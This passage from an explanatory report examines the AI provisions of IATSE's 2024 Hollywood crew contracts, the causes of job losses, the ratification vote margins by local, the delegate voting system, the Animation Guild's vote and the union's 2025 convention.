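The guild openly acknowledges the contract's limits in its answers. Asked whether members can refuse to use AI, it says that the employer has the right to use new technologies and that an employee can consult the employer "if time allows". It tells members to report displacement to a field representative right away, and to get the employer's written consent before putting any intellectual property into an AI system. It does not cite any grievance or arbitration award under Article L that would show members how displacement has been interpreted.

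In October 2026 IATSE appointed Jillian Arnold as its first Labor & Technology Intelligence Officer, a post created for this work (IATSE, 2026). Arnold, a video engineer, was elected president of the sound, video and projection workers' union, Local 695, in 2020. She also chaired IATSE's AI subcommittee during the 2024 talks that produced the current terms. Loeb said that Arnold would represent members on public policy and workplace problems.

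According to an extract from The Hollywood Reporter in the Labor Heritage Foundation's *IATSE's First Tech Czar Wants Crew Members Involved* (2026), Arnold would also take part in contract negotiations and retraining. Earlier that year, in her column *From the President*, Arnold (2026) had invited Local 695's members to send her examples of AI use, concerns and suggested "contract language".

On December 4, 2026, IATSE (2026) announced a partnership with the Mozilla Foundation, a nonprofit that campaigns for trustworthy AI. The two organizations plan to study how AI affects entertainment workers' jobs, privacy and working conditions, and to develop practical responses, but the partnership places no obligation on the studios. They have not yet published a research plan or a timetable. The findings would be most useful before May 1, 2027, less than five months after the announcement, which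 is the deadline for either side to request new negotiations on the Basic Agreement.

The first IATSE contract for visual effects workers at Apple Studios also sets standards on AI, and it guarantees minimum hours, according to the Labor Heritage Foundation's *Apple Studios Visual Effects Workers Secure First IATSE Contract* (2026). Guaranteed hours give workers some protection even when nobody can prove that AI reduced the work.

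### Job losses and their causes

Los Angeles County has lost more than a quarter of its film and television jobs since 2022, and production jobs fell by over 35 percent between October 2022 and February 2026, according to Hannan. These figures cover losses from every cause, and the decline began well before the AI terms took effect in August 2024. In June 2024, the Los Angeles Times reported that entertainment employment in the county was at its lowest in more than three decades.

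The strikes of 2023 halted productions, and streaming companies cut back. ProdPro's count of productions fell 20 percent worldwide from 2022 to 2024 and 40 percent in the United States. AI is a poor explanation for that difference, because producers abroad can use it too. FilmLA, the local film office, reported that filming of unscripted television in Los Angeles fell 57 percent in the second quarter of 2024 from a year earlier.

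Still, AI has probably taken some of the work. The filmmaker Tyler Perry said he had used it on two films instead of relying extensively on makeup artists. Matt Klimek, a sound editor on the Editors Guild's board, told Catoline that productions were booking the mixers who record replacement dialogue for much less time. But the guild's technology committee said industry consolidation might explain much of the work its members had lost.

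The displacement clause requires a link between particular prompts and a particular job loss, so a producer accused of breaking it could blame one of these other causes, such as a smaller budget or a canceled season. The union would need records from the production itself showing who used which tool and whose work it replaced, because countywide job figures could not establish that link.

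## How did the locals vote, and what does the margin show?

Members voted from July 14 to 17, 2024, and approved both contracts. IATSE announced on July 18 that the Basic Agreement had won 85.9 percent of the votes and the Area Standards Agreement 87.2 percent. Majorities in all 36 locals voted yes, including Local 800, where set designers and illustrators had campaigned against the deal.

Turnout across the two contracts was about 63 percent, down from 72 percent in 2021, when they last came up, although the union called it "historically high". About 70 percent of members under the Basic Agreement voted, but only about half of those under the Area Standards Agreement did, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Film, TV crew members overwhelmingly approve new contract with studios* (2024).

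At least three West Coast locals published their own results. IATSE Local 44, which represents property workers and set decorators among others, sent its members an exact count, and the costumers' union, IATSE Local 705, gave percentages. Repola gave the figures for the editors' union, Local 700, in *Cathy's Column*, a message thanking its members.

| Voters | Yes | Turnout |
|---|---|---|
| Local 700 (editors) | 92% | over 76% |
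| Local 44 (property workers) | 89.2% | 71.2% |
| Local 705 (costumers) | 79.9% | 65.7% |
| All Basic Agreement locals | 85.9% | about 70% |
| All Area Standards locals | 87.2% | about 50% |

IATSE Local 695's *News & Announcements* reported the ratification but not how the local's sound and video crews had voted. Local 800 and Local 600, the cinematographers' guild, do not appear to have published their results either.

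Local 800's margin matters most here. The no campaign lost in its own local, but it could have won 10 percent of the vote there or 49 percent. A rough calculation shows that a close result was possible. If 70 percent of the 45,000 workers under the Basic Agreement voted, about 4,400 people voted no. Roughly 1,300 of them were editors, property workers and costumers, which leaves about 3,100 in the other ten locals, or one in six of their voters. A local with 2,000 voters could have split almost evenly and lowered the overall yes vote by only about two percentage points. Even an exact figure for Local 800 would not show how its illustrators voted, because the local also represents art directors and other crafts.

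The three known results don't suggest that fear of AI drove the no vote. Editors, who have good reason to worry about AI, gave the contract the most support, while costumers, who do much of their work with physical clothes, gave it the least. Three locals are too few to establish a pattern, though, and the editors may have been following Repola, who had helped negotiate the deal and recommended it. After the vote, Repola still wrote that AI's effect on members needed "ongoing focused attention".

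### How delegates turn a split vote into a unanimous one

IATSE ratifies these contracts by delegate vote, not by a count of all members' votes. Each local has delegate votes based on its size, and all of them go to the side that wins a majority in that local, as TV Technology's *IATSE Members Ratify New Contracts in a Close Vote* explains.

In Local 44, 3,405 members voted yes and 409 voted no. All of the local's delegate votes therefore counted as yes, as they would have if the 409 had not voted. The same happened in every other local, so the delegate count was unanimous for both contracts, even though around 6,000 people probably voted against one or the other.

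The delegate system did not change the outcome in 2024, because a direct count would also have ratified both contracts. It did in 2021, when members voted against that year's Basic Agreement by 50.4 percent to 49.6 percent, but the delegates passed it by 256 to 188.

A contract can win the delegate count but lose the members' vote if it wins narrowly in some locals and loses heavily in others. Suppose one local has 1,000 voters and ten delegates, and a second has 900 voters and nine delegates. The first votes yes by 510 to 490, and the second votes no by 630 to 270. The contract wins by ten delegates to nine, although members have rejected it by 1,120 votes to 780. In 2021, eight of the West Coast locals voted yes and five voted no.

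The vote on the Area Standards Agreement was also close that year. The agreement won 52 percent of members' votes and carried the delegates 103 to 94, with nine of the 23 locals against. Loeb called the whole exercise "a democratic process" and said the close result was a chance to teach members about collective bargaining.

The popular vote in 2024 showed which side had won, even without the delegate count. Support for the Basic Agreement among voters had risen by 36 percentage points in three years, and Loeb said of the members that "their will is clear".

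### One vote on the whole package

Loeb was right about the contracts as a whole, but his statement also listed "critical protections preventing misuse of artificial intelligence from displacing IATSE members" among the gains that members had endorsed. The vote cannot show that members thought the AI terms offered such protection, because they could not vote on the raises and the AI article separately.

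The rest of the package was attractive. Wages would rise by 7, 4 and 3.5 percent over the three years. The studios would cover the health plan's entire shortfall of almost $700 million, which the 2023 strikes had created, according to the minutes of the union's July 2024 board meeting (IATSE, 2024). Streaming programs would generate new payments to the health and pension plans. Crews would earn triple pay after 15 hours, and the slow year of 2023 would not count as a break in members' pension service. The employers had also wanted members to pay more for health care, but the union had prevented it.

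Outside Los Angeles, most crews would receive a further 2 percent a year for five years, to bring their pay into line with Maryland's higher rates. Employers' daily health contributions for television work there would rise by up to 23 percent.

An illustrator who disliked the AI terms could reasonably have voted for the contract as a whole. The union's board minutes describe those terms as provisions that "lay the groundwork for all future negotiations" over the technology, so someone who expected better terms in 2027 could also have voted yes.

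Chris Brandt, a storyboard artist who opposed the deal, predicted that it would pass by a wide margin. Opponents of the AI terms could evidently see that other issues would decide the vote.

Critics also complained that members had the full text for only four days. The union's summary had come out about two weeks before voting opened, but its omissions made the AI terms look somewhat stronger than they were. This is very unlikely to have decided the result, since so few people voted no, but it is another reason not to treat the margin as members' judgment of Article L.

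### Did members vote yes because they needed work?

The World Socialist Web Site said Loeb's claim about the members' will was "not true". It argued that many voters felt "an economic gun at their heads". In its view, they had watched the writers and actors hold long strikes for what it called meager results, and they doubted that their own leaders could run a better strike. The site also argued that a 14.5 percent raise would not make up for the 20 percent rise in Californian prices since 2020.

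That last comparison is unfair to the contract. The three raises compound to about 15.2 percent, and crews had already received raises under the 2021 deal, which the site leaves out. The site also offers no survey or interviews to show what voters were thinking.

Its main point is still plausible. Filming in Los Angeles was down 12.4 percent in the second quarter of 2024 from a year earlier, and many members had been short of work since the strikes began. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution reported that producers had held back a number of projects because crews might strike, so ratification was likely to bring some relief. A member who voted no would have risked more months without pay in the hope of a better clause on AI.

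The Teamsters and the Basic Crafts, a group of Hollywood unions, had bargained jointly with IATSE over health and retirement benefits. They also approved their own contracts, and did so overwhelmingly, according to TheWrap's *Teamsters, Basic Crafts Overwhelmingly Ratify Labor Contracts With AMPTP*.

In 2021 production was at historically high levels, so crews had less to lose by rejecting a contract, and about half of the voters voted no. By 2024 work was scarce and the offer was more generous. Either change would have raised the yes vote, and the totals cannot show which mattered more. The 2021 vote does show that IATSE members will vote against their leaders' advice in large numbers when they are unhappy enough, since the bargaining teams of all 36 locals had endorsed those contracts.

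### The Animation Guild's vote

The Animation Guild's vote five months later was a better test of feeling about AI. The guild's separate contract largely followed the parent union's pattern, as Brandon Jarratt had feared. The animators got the same three raises, and their AI protections included notification and consultation. Steve Kaplan, the guild's business representative, considered it an achievement that the deal included the advances other unions had already won.

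This time, three members of the negotiating committee announced that they would vote against the contract, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Animation Guild board defends contract deal as some members critique AI terms*. Mike Rianda, who directed "The Mitchells vs. the Machines", wrote that weak protections on AI and outsourcing "could lead to the loss of a lot of jobs". He also objected that the guild had failed to win minimum crew sizes to guard against cuts caused by AI. The contract set a staffing minimum only for writers. Joey Clift, a television writer, said that the few protections the committee had won "aren't the strong, common sense AI guardrails" that animation workers needed.

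Kelly Lynne D'Angelo, also a writer, made the most direct case for rejection. D'Angelo argued that a no vote might give the negotiators the leverage to win more, but acknowledged the risk: "Does it mean we may lose other things negotiated? Yes." Members had to decide whether seeking better terms on AI, outsourcing and staffing was worth that risk. If they voted no, the guild would resume talks with the studios, and it could call a strike authorization vote if those talks failed.

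The guild's executive board replied that more than 90 percent of the negotiating team supported the deal. It called generative AI "deeply concerning" but said that "union contracts alone cannot solve this challenge", and noted that larger unions with more leverage had not solved it either. That describes the other contracts fairly, but it doesn't answer D'Angelo, who was asking members to create leverage the guild did not yet have.

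Members ratified the contract in December 2024 with 76.1 percent of the valid votes, on a higher turnout than in the previous round, according to Animation Magazine's *Animation Guild Members Ratify New Contract* (2024). Almost 24 percent voted no, about ten points more than on the Basic Agreement. Many animators do the kind of drawing and design that image generators imitate, and the guild had helped pay for a study estimating that AI could eliminate 62,000 entertainment jobs within three years. Three of the guild's own negotiators had also told members that the AI terms were too weak.

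AI probably explains some of the extra opposition, although the argument was also about outsourcing and staffing. The result may also be the best available hint of how Local 800's illustrators and designers felt. But three in four voters accepted the deal, even though the animators had heard the objections in detail from people who had been present at the negotiations. That is evidence against the idea that a majority would have rejected the 2024 contracts if they had understood the AI terms.

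### Loeb's re-election in 2025

At IATSE's convention in Honolulu, held from July 28 to August 1, 2025, delegates re-elected Loeb, the general secretary-treasurer and 13 vice presidents by acclamation, according to the union. TheWrap's *Matthew Loeb Secures Another Term as IATSE International President at Union Convention* reports that Loeb ran unopposed and that the union sets no term limits for his post.

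AI was on the agenda but was not an issue in the election. The delegates passed a resolution calling for protections and training to soften the effects of AI on entertainment workers. Catoline reports in *IATSE Convention Commits to the Fight to Bring Jobs Home* that their top priority was a federal tax incentive to keep film and television production in the United States. Scott George, who had succeeded Repola as head of the Editors Guild, told the convention that the loss of jobs to subsidized production overseas was "the biggest threat our industry has ever faced". Because George led a local so exposed to AI, his view makes it less surprising that nobody challenged Loeb over Article L.

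However, an unopposed election is weak evidence of what members think. Only convention delegates vote for the president. Loeb had also run unopposed at the IATSE conventions of 2017 and 2021. In 2021, IATSE said the lack of rival candidates showed "overwhelming support for the union's leadership". Later that year, a narrow majority of West Coast voters rejected the contract those leaders had negotiated.

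That defeat, and the delegates' reversal of it, led some members to form the Caucus of Rank-and-File Entertainment Workers (CREW) in 2022. The caucus prepared 11 proposals for the Honolulu convention, according to Labor Notes' *In Uncertain Times for Entertainment, IATSE Reformers See a Way Forward* (2025). The proposals included letting members elect the president directly and ending the delegate system for contract votes. It is unclear how far they got.

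The convention changed the union's rules on ratification. Under the amendment printed in IATSE's *Official Bulletin* (2025), members of the West Coast locals "shall ratify the Basic Agreement by secret ballot", and members under the Area Standards Agreement must ratify theirs the same way. F. Hudson Miller, the Editors Guild's vice president, called the change "huge", although Area Standards members had already voted on their contract in 2021 and 2024. The printed wording doesn't mention delegates, so it is uncertain whether the union will still use them to count the vote on the next contracts in 2027.
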